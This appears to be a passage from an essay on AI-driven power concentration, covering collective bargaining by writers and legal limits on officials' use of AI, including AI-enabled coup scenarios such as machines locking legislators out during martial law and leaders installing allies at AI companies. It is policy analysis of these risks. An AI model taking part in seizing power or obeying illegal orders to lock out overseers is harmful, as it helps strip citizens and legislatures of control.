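Collective bargaining is a remedy for drift because it is meant to preserve something AI companies need from people. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers, artists and others negotiate together over the use of their work for AI. A single writer has almost no leverage, because copying is nearly free and a company can use someone else's text, but a group that represents most writers can refuse to supply new work. Competition authorities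 would first have to confirm that such groups are legal, since the law could treat them as cartels.

Vincent and colleagues think ordinary regulation would not be enough, partly because AI companies have so much political influence. But the same companies could lobby against the legal protection that bargaining needs. The bargaining groups would also lose their leverage if AI learned mainly from its own experiments or from text written by other AI systems, so bargaining may work only while people produce information that AI can't.

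### Legal limits on officials' use of AI

Legal limits apply most directly to coups. A law could require military AI to refuse illegal orders, forbid officials from giving it secret instructions, and make them keep records that courts and parliament can inspect. The best recent evidence that such limits can work comes from South Korea, where the constitution obliges the president to lift martial law when a majority of parliament demands it. But parliament's vote to end martial law succeeded only because legislators could still get into the building, and machines ordered to lock the doors might have done so without hesitation.

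Exceptions often weaken laws that restrict AI. The European Union's AI Act restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, but none of the law applies to systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes, which are the uses that matter most in a coup.

Leaders can also turn the safeguards to their own advantage. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* warned that leaders might respond to the danger by putting allies in charge of AI companies, so that if anyone seized power, it would be their side. Inspectors offer little protection against a president who can dismiss them, so legislators could let opposition parties and courts appoint some of them, and require several inspectors to approve any change to the orders that military AI will obey. Those rules would be easiest to pass before the systems are in use, while the government still needs people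 who can refuse orders.
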